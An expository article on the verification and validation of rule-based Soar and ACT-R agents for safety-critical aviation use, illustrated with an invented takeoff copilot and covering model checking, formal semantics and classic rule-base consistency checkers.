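# Why rule-based agents in cognitive architectures are hard to verify and validate for safety-critical use

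## Rule-based agents and what assurance asks of them

A cognitive architecture is a fixed computer program that supplies an artificial agent with its memories, its decision procedure and its ways of learning. An engineer builds an agent by writing its knowledge, mostly as condition-action rules, without changing the program. When a rule's conditions match the current situation, its actions apply. According to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used architectures. Research teams have built Soar agents that act as copilots in flight simulators, and some have worked towards clearing such agents to fly autonomous aircraft. A system whose failure can kill people needs evidence, before it enters service, that it will behave as required. That evidence is hard to produce for rule-based agents, partly because of how the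 architectures work.

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) compares an architecture to a building, whose rooms and roof stay fixed while the occupants move the furniture. The same Soar program can run a copilot or a computer game character, and only the contents of its memories differ. The term now also covers agents that run on language models, as in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). Soar and ACT-R are the older kind, in which explicit rules drive behaviour.

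*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule-based copilot for urban air mobility, meaning short passenger flights over cities. The agent compares the position from GPS with the positions from a laser scanner and an inertial sensor, warns the pilot when tall buildings have made GPS unreliable, and helps find another landing site when a damaged vehicle blocks the pad. The pilot makes the final decision. The team surveyed several rule-based systems, including ACT-R, and chose Soar because it has several kinds of memory and learning, runs on embedded computers, and expresses its rules in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties. People can also read such rules, so a pilot can compare them with a checklist.

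In Soar, working memory holds the agent's current facts, such as sensor readings, goals, and intermediate conclusions. Procedural memory holds the rules, semantic memory holds general facts about the world, and episodic memory holds a record of past experience.

The architecture also includes learning. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extends the urban copilot so that it learns when a pilot wants a warning about a sensor. The copilot always warns when the error is large enough to threaten safety and stays silent when the error is normal. For errors in between, it learns from a reward of +1 when its choice matches the pilot's preference and a penalty of −1 when it does not. The pilot in these trials was a script and the sensor errors were artificial, so the trials show that the mechanism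 works but not how it would cope with a real pilot whose preferences change.

### A copilot with two rules

The copilot described next is invented and much smaller than any real one. It monitors a takeoff and speaks to the human pilot, who has the controls. Its rules depend on V1, the speed above which the pilot must continue the takeoff because too little runway remains to stop. In this example, V1 is 140 knots.

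- **Abandon rule:** if the aircraft is on its takeoff roll, an engine has failed and the airspeed is below 140 knots, propose *abandon takeoff*.
- **Continue rule:** if the aircraft is on its takeoff roll, an engine has failed and the airspeed is 140 knots or more, propose *continue takeoff*.

*Abandon takeoff* and *continue takeoff* are operators, Soar's term for candidate actions. Each has a simple application rule that turns the operator into a spoken call once the agent chooses it.

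eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols* gives the US regulatory definition of V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop within the available distance. V1 is also the lowest speed at which, after the critical engine has failed, the pilot can continue and still reach the required height in the distance allowed. At exactly 140 knots, then, the definition permits either course, and the invented rules specify continuing.

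### One decision cycle in Soar

Suppose an engine fails during takeoff. Soar's cycle, as Laird describes it, begins with an input phase that copies the new sensor data into working memory, which then records that the aircraft is on its takeoff roll at 120 knots with a failed engine.

Next, Soar compares the rules' conditions with working memory. Older rule-based systems pick one matching rule and fire it. Soar fires all the matching rules in parallel, except those that apply operators, which wait for a later phase. Some rules only draw conclusions. Laird's example is a robot's rule that marks an object within eight inches as close enough to pick up, so that other rules don't have to repeat the measurement. Other rules propose operators. The copilot's abandon rule matches and proposes *abandon takeoff*, while the continue rule does not match. Soar withdraws a proposal as soon as the conditions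 behind it no longer hold.

Once operators have been proposed, evaluation rules can add preferences among them. A preference can rank one operator above another, mark an operator as best or worst, reject it, or assign it a number for the reward the agent expects. At 120 knots the copilot has only one candidate, so no ranking is needed. If the designer added a rule proposing a routine airspeed call, two operators would compete, and another rule would have to rank *abandon takeoff* higher. Rules continue to match and fire in waves until nothing more changes.

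A fixed decision procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator, here *abandon takeoff*. In the application phase, the rules for that operator fire, and the copilot's rule puts the word "abandon" in the speech buffer. Unlike a proposal, this change stays in memory after the rule stops matching. In the output phase, Soar sends the buffer's contents to the speech system, the pilot hears the call, and the cycle returns to input.

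If only the speed changes, to 150 knots, the continue rule matches instead of the abandon rule. Soar then selects *continue takeoff* as the only candidate, and the pilot hears "continue".

The cycle can also stall, which Soar's developers call an impasse. Laird lists three kinds:

- No rule proposes an operator. The two-rule copilot is in this position throughout a normal takeoff, because both of its rules require a failed engine.
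- Several operators compete and the preferences do not settle the choice, as would happen if the routine airspeed call had no ranking against *abandon takeoff*.
- The same operator stays selected cycle after cycle, either because the agent lacks the knowledge to carry it out or because the action takes time in the outside world.

In each case Soar opens a subgoal and runs the same cycle inside it, where the agent can plan, search its other memories or simply wait. Laird presents this as an advantage over programs that choose at random or halt when their knowledge runs out, and it is one for a general-purpose agent. For a safety engineer, it means the agent may respond to an unforeseen situation with reasoning that no designer wrote down. Soar can also store the outcome as a new rule, which is called chunking.

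Researchers use ACT-R mainly to model human thought. It consists of modules for vision, movement, goals and factual memory, each with a small buffer that the rules can read and change. In the version that Langley and colleagues describe, ACT-R gives every matching rule a utility, U = PG − C, where P is the estimated probability that the rule leads to the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost in time. It then adds random noise to each utility and fires the single rule with the highest total. If two rules have nearly equal utilities, the same situation can produce different actions on different runs. ACT-R also revises P and C from experience and can combine existing rules into new ones.

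### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook defines verification as proof that a finished product complies with its requirements, each of them a "shall" statement. The proof can come from test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation shows that the product achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment, so validating an agent includes showing that its stated requirements are the right ones.

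One requirement is that the copilot shall call for abandoning the takeoff whenever an engine fails below V1. Verification checks whether the abandon rule, run by Soar, always produces that call. But if the crew worked out V1 for a dry runway and heavy rain has since soaked it, an engine could fail at 135 knots, the copilot could call "abandon" as required, and the aircraft could still run off the end. Verification would not catch this, because the fault is in the requirement, which assumed the value of V1 was correct. Finding such faults is the job of validation. O'Halloran (2008), in *How to Soar with CSP*, similarly divided the certification of Soar agents for autonomous aircraft into validating the agent's safety and verifying its implementation.

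Assurance is the wider work of building justified confidence in a system. It usually produces an assurance case, or safety case. A briefing from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows this as a structure of claims supported by evidence. Certification is an authority's decision to accept such evidence. Fisher and his co-authors, writing on unmanned aircraft, describe it as the government approval an aircraft needs before it can do civil work. In a 2016 report on adaptive systems, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, made certification depend on a safety case and on disciplined design of the system and its software, for which aviation has detailed standards. These sources all come from aerospace and defence. The distinction between verification and validation applies to cars or medical devices more readily than the approval process does.

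### Model checking on four states

Testing is the familiar way to verify software, but each test covers only a run that somebody chose to try. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that testing scales poorly as systems become more complex and autonomous, and they used model checking for their copilot. A model checker takes a mathematical model of a system, along with a property, which is a requirement written in a logic the tool can process. It then searches all the model's behaviours for one that violates the property.

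The two-rule copilot is small enough to check by hand. During the takeoff roll, its rules depend only on whether the speed has reached V1 and whether an engine has failed, which gives four states. The model starts in state 1 and leaves out lift-off and braking to lower speeds.

| State | Airspeed | Engines | Copilot's call | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below V1 | all running | none | 1, 2, 3 |
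| 2 | below V1 | one failed | "abandon" | 2, 4 |
| 3 | at or above V1 | all running | none | 3, 4 |
| 4 | at or above V1 | one failed | "continue" | 4 |

One sensible property to check is that the copilot never calls "continue" below V1. A search from state 1 reaches all four states, and the copilot makes that call only in state 4, where the speed is at or above V1. The property therefore holds for every run of the model, however long.

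Another is that the copilot never calls "continue" after it has called "abandon". The search finds that this one fails on the path from state 1 to state 2 to state 4, which a model checker would print as a counterexample. In the aircraft, an engine might fail at 138 knots. The copilot calls "abandon", but the speed reaches 141 before the brakes take hold. On the next cycle Soar withdraws the old proposal, the continue rule matches, and the pilot, already braking, hears "continue". Each rule is reasonable by itself, and tests at 120 and 150 knots would both pass.

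A simple repair is for the copilot to record in working memory that it has called "abandon", and for the continue rule to fire only if no such record exists. But the new fact can be present or absent in each of the four states, so the model now has up to eight. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles that maximum, and twenty such facts have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Tools such as nuXmv, the checker that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, work on formulas that describe whole sets of states at once. This lets them handle larger models, but the number of states can still grow too large to check.

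Counterexamples from real projects can be just as short. Ganeriwala and colleagues modelled their copilot together with its pilot and let the pilot ignore a warning. The analysis found a two-step run in which the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor, even though a reliable one was available and the pilot had never objected to switching sensors.

### Two sources of difficulty

The result about the four states applies to the copilot only if the states change in the way that Soar would run the rules. The table assumes that the agent reads the airspeed once per cycle, that Soar withdraws the abandon proposal as soon as its conditions fail, and that the call goes out in the same cycle. These assumptions come from an English description of Soar, not from the two rules, and Soar itself is a large program in C and C++. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count first-order logic among the reasons for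 choosing Soar. That logic covers the conditions and actions of a single rule, but not the order of firing, the withdrawal of proposals or the handling of an impasse. ACT-R has the same weakness. In *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, Gall and Frühwirth (2017) found that it lacked a computational formalization of its rule system, and that its many implementations and extensions made formal reasoning harder still. The rules lack a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of every step that the agent can take, so their meaning is not fixed in a form that supports proof.

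The rules can also change in service. Chunking adds rules, and reinforcement learning, the method behind the copilot that learns its pilot's wishes, changes the numbers Soar uses to choose among operators. Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that such advances make assurance and certification harder. Their own architectural model illustrates the difficulty because it represents the warnings and replies that copilot and pilot exchange, but not how a reply alters later warnings. According to DARPA's briefing, the standard approach to assurance applies only to systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood environments. If Soar adds a third rule to the invented copilot after it enters service, the search of the four states no longer covers the agent in use.

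## What makes an agent description non-formal

A formal description of an agent has an exact syntax that determines which texts count as rules, and a formal semantics that defines mathematically what each rule makes the agent do.

A state s is everything the agent holds at one moment, including its working memory, preferences and selected operator. A semantics for a rule base defines a relation s → s′, which holds exactly when an agent with those rules can pass from s to s′ in one step. A run is a chain of such steps from a permitted starting state. With this relation defined, "the copilot never calls 'continue' below V1" becomes a mathematical claim about all runs. The table of four states in the previous section was such a relation, worked out by hand from an English account of Soar.

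A description is non-formal if it lacks either a formal syntax or a formal semantics. Soar's rules have a formal syntax, so the program rejects a rule with an unclosed bracket, but they lack a formal semantics. To find out what an accepted rule does, an engineer has to read the manual, which is written in English, or run the program and watch.

### Ambiguity, nondeterminism and opacity

A non-formal description need not be vague, unpredictable or hard to read, and a formal one can be both unpredictable and hard to read.

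The instruction "call 'abandon' if an engine has failed and the speed is below V1 or the runway is blocked" is ambiguous. It could mean that a blocked runway is enough by itself, or that an engine must have failed too. A formal language prevents this by fixing how "and" and "or" group. An English sentence can be unambiguous and still not be formal. "Never call 'continue' below 140 knots" has only one sensible reading, but a model checker cannot use it until someone translates it into a formal language.

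A nondeterministic description permits several next steps from the same state. It can still be formal, because the relation links s to several states s′. *A Specification of the Soar Cognitive Architecture in Z* (Milnes, Pelton and colleagues, 1992) defines Soar's choice between equally good operators this way, so any of them may come next. A model checker handles such a definition by trying every possibility.

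A description is opaque if people cannot follow it. The usual example is a neural network with fixed weights. Its definition is exact, because arithmetic determines its output for every input, but nobody can read the reasons for an output from the weights. People can read a Soar rule, which helps with validation, but the rule still lacks a formal semantics.

### What a Soar rule leaves to the architecture

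The copilot's abandon rule consists of three conditions and a proposal, but whether the pilot hears "abandon" also depends on factors that are not in the rule.

An agent description is non-formal partly because its rules do not state the order in which they fire, and their order in the file does not determine it. Suppose the designer adds a rule that concludes from a drop in fan speed that an engine has failed. Although neither this rule nor the abandon rule, which responds to engine failure, mentions waves, Soar fires rules in waves, so the abandon rule can then match only in a later wave, after that conclusion has reached working memory.

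The choice of operator also makes an agent description non-formal. According to the online Soar manual, the preferences may produce a clear winner, an impasse, or a group of equally acceptable operators, from which Soar picks at random. In the manual's example of a program that stacks three blocks, six moves are open at the start and Soar may take any of them.

Soar also decides how long a fact lasts. Like a proposal, a fact that a rule only infers disappears when the rule's conditions stop holding. The manual lists six ways a fact can leave working memory. Programmers write only one of these, as an action in a rule, and the sensors or the architecture cause the other five. Penn State's *Soar*, an old list of frequently asked questions, includes "why do values keep vanishing?", so programmers have evidently found this confusing.

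The rules do not declare types. In Soar, a value can be a number, a string or a pointer to another object (Laird, 2021, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*), and no rule has to state which of these an airspeed is. The labels also have no meaning to the architecture. The Soar manual gives the example of a program that would run just as well if it called its blocks "chandeliers". If the sensor link writes "airspeed" and a rule tests "air-speed", Soar accepts the rule, but the rule never matches. Anyone who translates the rules for a model checker has to supply the missing types, and a wrong guess can produce a false proof.

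### Three correct rules that fail together

Suppose the airline's procedures call for continuing after a tyre bursts at high speed, because an aircraft with a damaged wheel brakes badly. The designer adds a third rule to the copilot:

- **Tyre rule:** if the aircraft is on its takeoff roll, a tyre has burst and the airspeed is 100 knots or more, propose *continue takeoff*.

Each of the three rules is correct for the fault it was written for. But if a tyre bursts at 120 knots and a piece of rubber wrecks an engine, the abandon rule proposes *abandon takeoff* and the tyre rule proposes *continue takeoff*. V1 is still 20 knots away, so the copilot should call "abandon", but its actual call depends on how the system resolves the conflict.

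| How the system chooses | What the pilot hears at 120 knots |
|---|---|
| Soar, with no preference between the two operators | nothing, because of an impasse |
| Soar, with the two operators marked as equally acceptable | "abandon" or "continue", at random |
| ACT-R, with the same rules rewritten for it | the call whose rule has the higher utility after noise |
| A simpler system that fires the first matching rule in the file | "abandon", if the abandon rule comes first |

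In the first row, Soar opens a subgoal in which the copilot has no rules for making the choice, so it stays silent. If the aircraft gains four knots a second, it reaches V1 five seconds later. The abandon rule then stops matching and the continue rule starts, so two rules now propose *continue takeoff*. The copilot still makes no call, even though these rules agree, because each rule creates its own operator object. Soar treats the two objects as separate candidates despite their shared name, with no preference between them.

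The designer can repair this by adding preferences that rank *abandon takeoff* higher when speed is below V1 and mark duplicate proposals as equally acceptable. But no one could find the fault or confirm the repair by reading only the three rules.

### The argument from missing semantics

The example supports a general argument against using such agents where lives are at stake:

1. A proof that an agent meets a requirement needs a formal semantics for its rules, because otherwise there is no defined set of runs for the proof to cover.
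2. Soar and ACT-R have no formal semantics.
3. Therefore nobody can prove a Soar or ACT-R agent correct as written.

The first premise holds even though Soar's program is itself exact. Compiled for a given computer, the program does something definite with every rule, so it could serve as the definition. But a proof about a two-rule copilot would then have to reason about all of Soar's source code, and it would hold for only one release. Any bug in Soar would also count as correct behaviour, since the program would define what is correct. The premise applies only to agents as written, however. An engineer can always build a separate mathematical model of an agent and prove things about that, but whether the model matches the agent is then an open question.

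Researchers have published formal definitions of large parts of both ACT-R and Soar. The engineers who model-checked a Soar copilot in 2018 were therefore wrong to claim without qualification that the learning architectures they had surveyed, including these two, have no semantics.

### Formal definitions of ACT-R

Gall and Frühwirth, who had complained that ACT-R lacked a formalization, set out to provide one. In their definition, a state has four parts:

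- the store of facts
- the contents of each buffer, with the delay before the rules can see them
- additional information, such as the utilities of rules
- the time

A rule matches when the visible contents of the buffers fit its conditions. When the rule fires, it replaces the contents of the buffers it acts on. A separate "no rule" step lets a requested fact arrive from memory.

The running example is a child counting. The goal buffer holds the number 1, and the fact that 2 follows 1 is still being retrieved from memory, so no rule can match yet. A "no rule" step makes the fact visible. The counting rule then matches, changes the number in the goal buffer to 2 and requests the fact about which number follows 2.

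This general scheme leaves many details to each version of ACT-R. To get something they could analyse, Gall and Frühwirth defined a more specific "abstract semantics", which sets all times to zero and lets any matching rule fire. They then translated ACT-R models into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language with a formal semantics and its own analysis tools. They proved that the translation is sound and complete, which means that for any model M and states σ and σ′,

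σ → σ′ in M if and only if chr(σ) → chr(σ′) in chr(M),

where chr marks the translated version. The translation therefore neither loses a step nor adds one.

The abstract semantics leaves out timing, learning, forgetting and the method of choosing between matching rules. These omissions do no harm for some purposes. Gall and Frühwirth had earlier written a more detailed semantics for the core of ACT-R's standard implementation and shown that the abstract version permits every step of the detailed one. So if no abstract run contains a "continue" call below V1, no detailed run contains one either. Such a proof does not depend on the utilities, because it covers every choice they could lead to.

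A violation in the abstract version is weaker evidence. For an ACT-R copilot with the three takeoff rules, the abstract semantics permits "continue" at 120 knots. If the designer had given the abandon rule a much higher utility and turned off the noise, the real system would never call "continue" at that speed, and the violation would be a false alarm. A semantics without time also cannot be used to prove that the copilot speaks within a second.

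*A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) uses the definition to build an automatic test for confluence, the property that a program gives the same result for the same input whichever rules fire. The test is decidable, so a computer can always complete it, and it identifies the rules that break the property. The abandon and tyre rules are the kind of pair the test is meant to find.

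Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, restored the timing by representing ACT-R as a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Each rule and each fact in memory has its own automaton. The network waits for a fixed time, finds the rules that match, fires one of them and repeats. They wanted to find errors in models of human thought, because a faulty model can lead researchers to wrongly accept or reject a psychological theory.

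Langenfeld and colleagues found that the analysis scaled well as the number of rules and facts grew, both on artificial models and on one model from the research literature. But they assumed perfect memory, whereas ACT-R normally fails to retrieve facts that have fallen out of use.

Turning prose into mathematics is also error-prone. Gall and Frühwirth built on an earlier formalization by Albrecht and Westphal, and found that it used a set of facts it never defined and had no step for when a request is pending but no rule matches. Both teams worked from descriptions of ACT-R, so their proofs and analyses apply to their formal definitions and do not establish that the program people run conforms to them.

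### The 1992 specification of Soar

Soar has had a formal specification since 1992. When Milnes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began rewriting Soar's program in January 1990, they found that their limited understanding of the architecture was hindering the work. The papers and the manual were out of date, too general and in places inconsistent with the program. They therefore specified the sixth version of Soar in Z, a notation based on set theory, and hoped the result would become the standard definition.

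The Z specification of Soar 6 covers rule matching, preferences, impasses, chunking, input and output, and the main loop. It therefore defines most of the behavior that a rule leaves open. An operation in Z relates the values before a change to the values after it, but Z does not define which operation comes next. Milnes and colleagues first described the order in English, which proved imprecise, and then used state machines. Each operation can occur only when a counter that records the machine's current state has the required value.

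Z specifications cannot be run, so the team could not debug theirs that way. Numbers appear only in an appendix, and the copilot's comparisons with 140 knots would depend on that appendix. The team also offered a coding discipline for keeping a program close to the specification, but this discipline is weaker than a proof that the program conforms to it.

The specification's age is the larger problem. It lacks the reinforcement learning, semantic memory and episodic memory shown in Laird's 2022 diagram of Soar. The parts of Soar it does cover have also changed. Softpedia's *What's new in Soar 9.3.2*, a copy of the release notes, records that version 9.2.0, released in December 2009, changed how Soar handles conflicts between operators. An engineer who used the 1992 text to predict how current Soar resolves these conflicts could be wrong.

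Formalizations do exist, and Laird's 2021 comparison of the two architectures refers readers to one. However, the definitions by Gall and Frühwirth, Langenfeld and colleagues, and Milnes and colleagues each cover only an older version or a part of an architecture, and none comes with a proof that the running program conforms to it. An engineer can therefore prove properties of an agent that stays within a defined part, but only by assuming that the program matches the definition there. O'Halloran's translation of Soar into CSP, a notation for communicating processes, and the 2018 copilot study both work with such a part.

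### Plain-language instructions as rules

The argument differs for the language agents that *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes. Suppose the copilot's designer replaces the three rules with English sentences, such as "if an engine fails before V1, tell the pilot to abandon the takeoff". A program joins these sentences to the current sensor readings and passes the text to a language model. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program picks one piece. This repeats until the reply is complete, and the program then sends it to the speech system.

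Strictly speaking, this agent has an exact definition, because the network's weights and the method of picking text determine the probability of every reply to every input, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If the program always picks the most probable text, the agent is deterministic. The claim that the agent has no semantics, taken literally, is therefore weaker here than it is for Soar.

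But that definition does not connect the instructions to the behaviour in a way an engineer can use. According to Laird's 2021 comparison, ACT-R and Soar respond almost entirely to the form of the data and not to its content. If the designer replaced "abandon" with "x17" in every rule and in the speech system's table, Soar would make the same choices. A language model responds to the words themselves, so rewording an instruction can change the reply. No syntax separates valid instructions from invalid ones, and only the network determines whether a partial loss of power counts as "an engine fails".

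The argument that agent descriptions lack a formal semantics is stronger for English instructions to a neural network than for Soar rules. The designer of a Soar agent can write down what a rule does, at least for a restricted part of the language, and check that translation against the manual or the program. With an English instruction, the translator has to decide what the sentence means, and nothing guarantees that the network will act on the same meaning. A proof about the translated sentence would help with validation by showing that the instruction is a good one, but it would not show that the agent follows it.

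An engineer could instead try to prove a property of the network itself, with the instructions as part of its input. The network has the semantics that a proof needs, but its size and opacity make the proof difficult. The proof would also cover only the exact wording and weights analysed.

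## Checking a rule base for conflicts and gaps

The oldest way to check a rule base is to use a program that searches the rules, without running them, for rules that contradict each other and for situations that no rule covers. This method does not need a formal semantics for the architecture. Engineers developed it for expert systems, which are programs that use rules to give specialist advice, such as what dose of a drug to prescribe.

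### Six faults

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) defined redundancy, subsumption, conflict and missing rules. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) restated these faults in first-order logic, together with circular rules and rules that can never fire. The examples below are for the invented copilot and omit the condition that the aircraft is on its takeoff roll.

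| Fault | Definition | Example with two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Both rules match in the same situation and reach the same conclusion | "Engine failed, speed below 140: abandon" and "speed below 140, engine failed: abandon" |
| Subsumption | Both rules reach the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions | "Engine failed, speed below 140: abandon" and "engine failed, speed below 140, runway wet: abandon" |
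| Conflict | Both rules match in the same situation and reach incompatible conclusions | "Engine failed, speed below 140: abandon" and "tyre burst, speed 100 or more: continue" |
| Circularity | Each rule's conclusion is a condition of the other | "Engine failed: thrust is uneven" and "thrust is uneven: engine failed" |
| Unreachable rule | No input or other rule can supply one of the rule's conditions | "Fan speed collapsed: engine-failed" and "engine-failure: abandon", where the labels differ |
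| Missing case | No rule reaches a conclusion in a situation that can occur | "Engine failed, speed below 140: abandon" and "engine failed, speed above 140: continue", which leave out exactly 140 |

Preece and colleagues treat these faults as signs of probable errors. The wet-runway rule may be a harmless repetition, or its designer may have meant to give it a lower speed. According to Suwa and colleagues, only a conflict is certain to be an error. A redundant pair can work well for years, until someone changes one rule but not the other.

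### Comparing rules in a table

Suwa and colleagues wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford on experimental cancer treatments. The checker groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one chemotherapy. It then lists all the conditions those rules use and makes a table with a row for each combination of their values, so n yes-or-no conditions produce 2ⁿ rows. Two rules that match in the same row are redundant if they set the parameter to the same value and in conflict if they set it to different values. A row without a rule is a missing case.

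Their worked example concerns the dose of the drug cytoxan. Its three conditions give 2³ = 8 rows.

| Do blood counts permit a full dose? | First cycle of treatment? | First cycle after radiation? | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | rule 80 sets the dose |
| no | yes | yes | rules 67 and 667 are redundant |
| yes | yes | no | default rule 76 sets the dose |
| no | yes | no | no rule |
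| yes | no | yes | rule 82 sets the dose |
| no | no | yes | rules 69 and 600 conflict |
| yes | no | no | default rule 76 sets the dose |
| no | no | no | no rule |

The conflict could have harmed a patient, because when blood counts call for a smaller dose, rule 69 reduces it and rule 600 does not. The checker can report the disagreement, but an oncologist has to decide which rule is right. Rule 76 also matches in the first row and gives a different dose from rule 80. The checker does not report this as a conflict, because ONCOCIN tries default rules only after the ordinary ones have failed, and each rule is labeled as one kind or the other.

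*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, reports that the team ran the checker while building ONCOCIN and found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The checker also found conflicts and redundancies, mostly because someone had given a rule the wrong context. Some of the rules it reported as missing were for meaningless combinations of conditions, so a person had to review the results. The specialists and engineers also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules, which helps with validation.

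*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program for expert systems built with Lockheed's software. CHECK compares rules in pairs. Since m rules form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, the copilot's three takeoff rules form 3 pairs, and a thousand rules form 499,500. For each pair, CHECK records whether the conditions are the same, different or contradictory, or whether one set contains the other, and it does the same for the conclusions. A rule is subsumed if it has the same conclusion as another rule and its conditions include all of the other rule's conditions. CHECK also records in a table where one rule's conclusion is a condition of another, and any loop in that table is a circular chain.

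CHECK would miss the conflict between the abandon rule and the tyre rule, because neither rule's conditions include the other's. A table like ONCOCIN's would show it in the row for a failed engine, a burst tyre and a speed between 100 and 140 knots.

### Following chains of rules

Some faults involve a chain of rules. Suppose the copilot has these three:

- If the fire warning is on, conclude that an engine is on fire.
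- If an engine is on fire and the speed is below 140 knots, propose *abandon takeoff*.
- If the fire warning is on and the speed is 100 knots or more, propose *continue takeoff*.

At 120 knots with the warning on, the agent proposes both operators. CHECK would not report this, because the two proposal rules have different conditions and only the first rule connects them.

KB-Reducer, which Ginsberg built at AT&T Bell Laboratories, finds such faults by tracing each conclusion back to the system's inputs. As Preece and colleagues explain, it first sorts the rules into levels. The first and third rules above are at level 0 because they depend only on inputs, and the second is at level 1 because it depends on a conclusion from level 0. The program then works up through the levels and records the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. *Abandon takeoff* requires the fire warning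 and a speed below 140, while *continue takeoff* requires the fire warning and a speed of at least 100. Both sets can hold at once, so KB-Reducer reports a potential contradiction. If the rules form a loop, the program cannot assign levels, and someone has to remove the loop before the other checks can run.

Following chains of rules takes much longer than comparing rules in pairs. KB-Reducer took ten hours on a workstation of the time to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. With n inputs, up to 3ⁿ sets are possible, because each input can be required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant. Ginsberg expected real rule bases to produce far fewer, since few designers would write rules that distinguish so many cases.

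Unlike KB-Reducer, the COVER tool from Preece's group at Concordia University also checks for missing cases. One of its test systems had 144 rules and 49 inputs, each with three possible values. A complete table would have had 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³, but COVER generated only about 11,000 combinations. It starts with the smallest combinations, and once it finds one that no rule covers, it skips all the larger combinations that contain it. It also combines only inputs that existing rules connect. This second shortcut is risky for safety, because COVER may not check two failures together if the designer never thought of them happening together.

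Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran the verification tool COVER on five expert systems that their developers had already tested and delivered to users. It still found errors. A NASA fault-diagnosis system had a rule that could never fire because it required one device to be off while another was on, which could not occur. The first condition should have been "on". In a health-care planning system, one rule set "going home" to "no" for a homeless patient, and another set it to "irrelevant".

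Other reports were false alarms. Some of the missing cases were situations where the system was meant to do nothing, and some subsumed rules were harmless because the system always tried the more specific rule first. Preece and Shinghal concluded that the most useful checks were those that needed the least computation, which look for conditions that nothing supplies and conclusions that nothing uses. However, five systems are a small sample, and Preece later described knowledge of how well such methods work as "very restricted and sparse" in *Building the Right System Right*.

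### Why a clean result shows little about a Soar agent

A Soar designer should still run the quick checks, which would catch a rule that tests "air-speed" when the sensor link writes "airspeed". But KB-Reducer and COVER are based on the assumption that new facts never cancel earlier conclusions, and Soar violates it each time it withdraws a proposal.

Preferences can also make a checker's report wrong. Suppose the designer ranks *abandon takeoff* above *continue takeoff* at speeds below V1. This resolves the conflict between the abandon and tyre rules, but a checker that ignores preferences still reports it. The same checker would miss the impasse above V1, because the continue and tyre rules both propose *continue takeoff* and so appear consistent. To predict that impasse, a checker would have to work out which preferences the rules create in each state, and it would also need a model of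 Soar's decision cycle.

A static checker can miss conflicts that develop over several cycles because it examines one situation at a time. The original abandon and continue rules never match at the same time, and together they cover every speed at which an engine can fail, so a static checker would find no conflict or gap between them. But the copilot can still call "abandon" just below V1 and "continue" a moment later.

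A rule base can also be consistent but wrong. If the designer enters V1 as 160 knots instead of 140 in both rules, there is still no conflict or gap between them. But at 150 knots the copilot calls "abandon", although too little runway remains to stop. Comparing the rules with each other cannot reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare them with the aircraft's performance data or a pilot's judgement.

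Bhattacharyya states in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* that design methods based on cognitive architectures cannot diagnose conflicts among rules, either during design or after the agent has adapted. The older checkers could find some of these conflicts during design, but engineers would have to run them again whenever the agent learned a new rule.

### Testing agents and comparing them with experts

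In *Patterns and Conflicts for the Specification and Verification of Cognitive Models*, a US Army paper dated 24 May 2004, Mili, MacKlem and colleagues observed that a model of a single task easily runs to thousands of rules. They wrote in the introduction that developers validated such models "exclusively" through extensive testing, but later wrote "mostly".

A computer can easily compare 3,000 rules in pairs, since there are only 4,498,500 pairs. Testing is harder because the result may depend on the order of events. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but over three cycles they have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible sequences. At one test a second, trying them all would take 34 years. Many of these sequences could never happen in an aircraft, but a rule-based copilot also has far more than ten inputs and runs for far more than three cycles. Testers can therefore try only a small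 sample of the possible sequences.

They also need to know what the agent should have done in each test. Mili and colleagues explain that developers usually compared a model's behaviour with results from experiments on people. This makes sense for a model of human thought, which should make the same mistakes as people, but a copilot should avoid those mistakes. Mili and colleagues therefore proposed writing the requirements of the task separately from the requirement to act like a human. They express each as a sequence of events that must happen or must never happen. In their example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks between pegs, and one forbidden sequence is picking up a second disk before putting down the first. For the copilot, "continue" after "abandon" would be a forbidden sequence, so this kind of requirement covers the fault that static checkers miss.

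Comparing an agent with an expert is difficult even when the expert is right, because two good pilots may do the same tasks in a different order. Scott Wallace, working with Laird, developed a method for this called behaviour bounding. It summarises an expert's recorded runs as a tree of goals, subgoals and actions, and keeps an ordering between two steps only if the expert always followed it. A second tree summarises the agent's runs. Any goals, actions or orderings in the agent's tree that do not fit the expert's are possible errors. A developer still has to examine each one, because the expert may not have needed that step in any recorded run.

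Behaviour bounding can find an error only if it occurs in a recorded run and the expert does not make the same error. Under those conditions, it could find the copilot's "continue" after "abandon". But a tree of goals and actions shows the speed at which the copilot made a call only if the designer includes it in the description of the action. Otherwise, "continue" at 130 knots would look the same as "continue" at 150.

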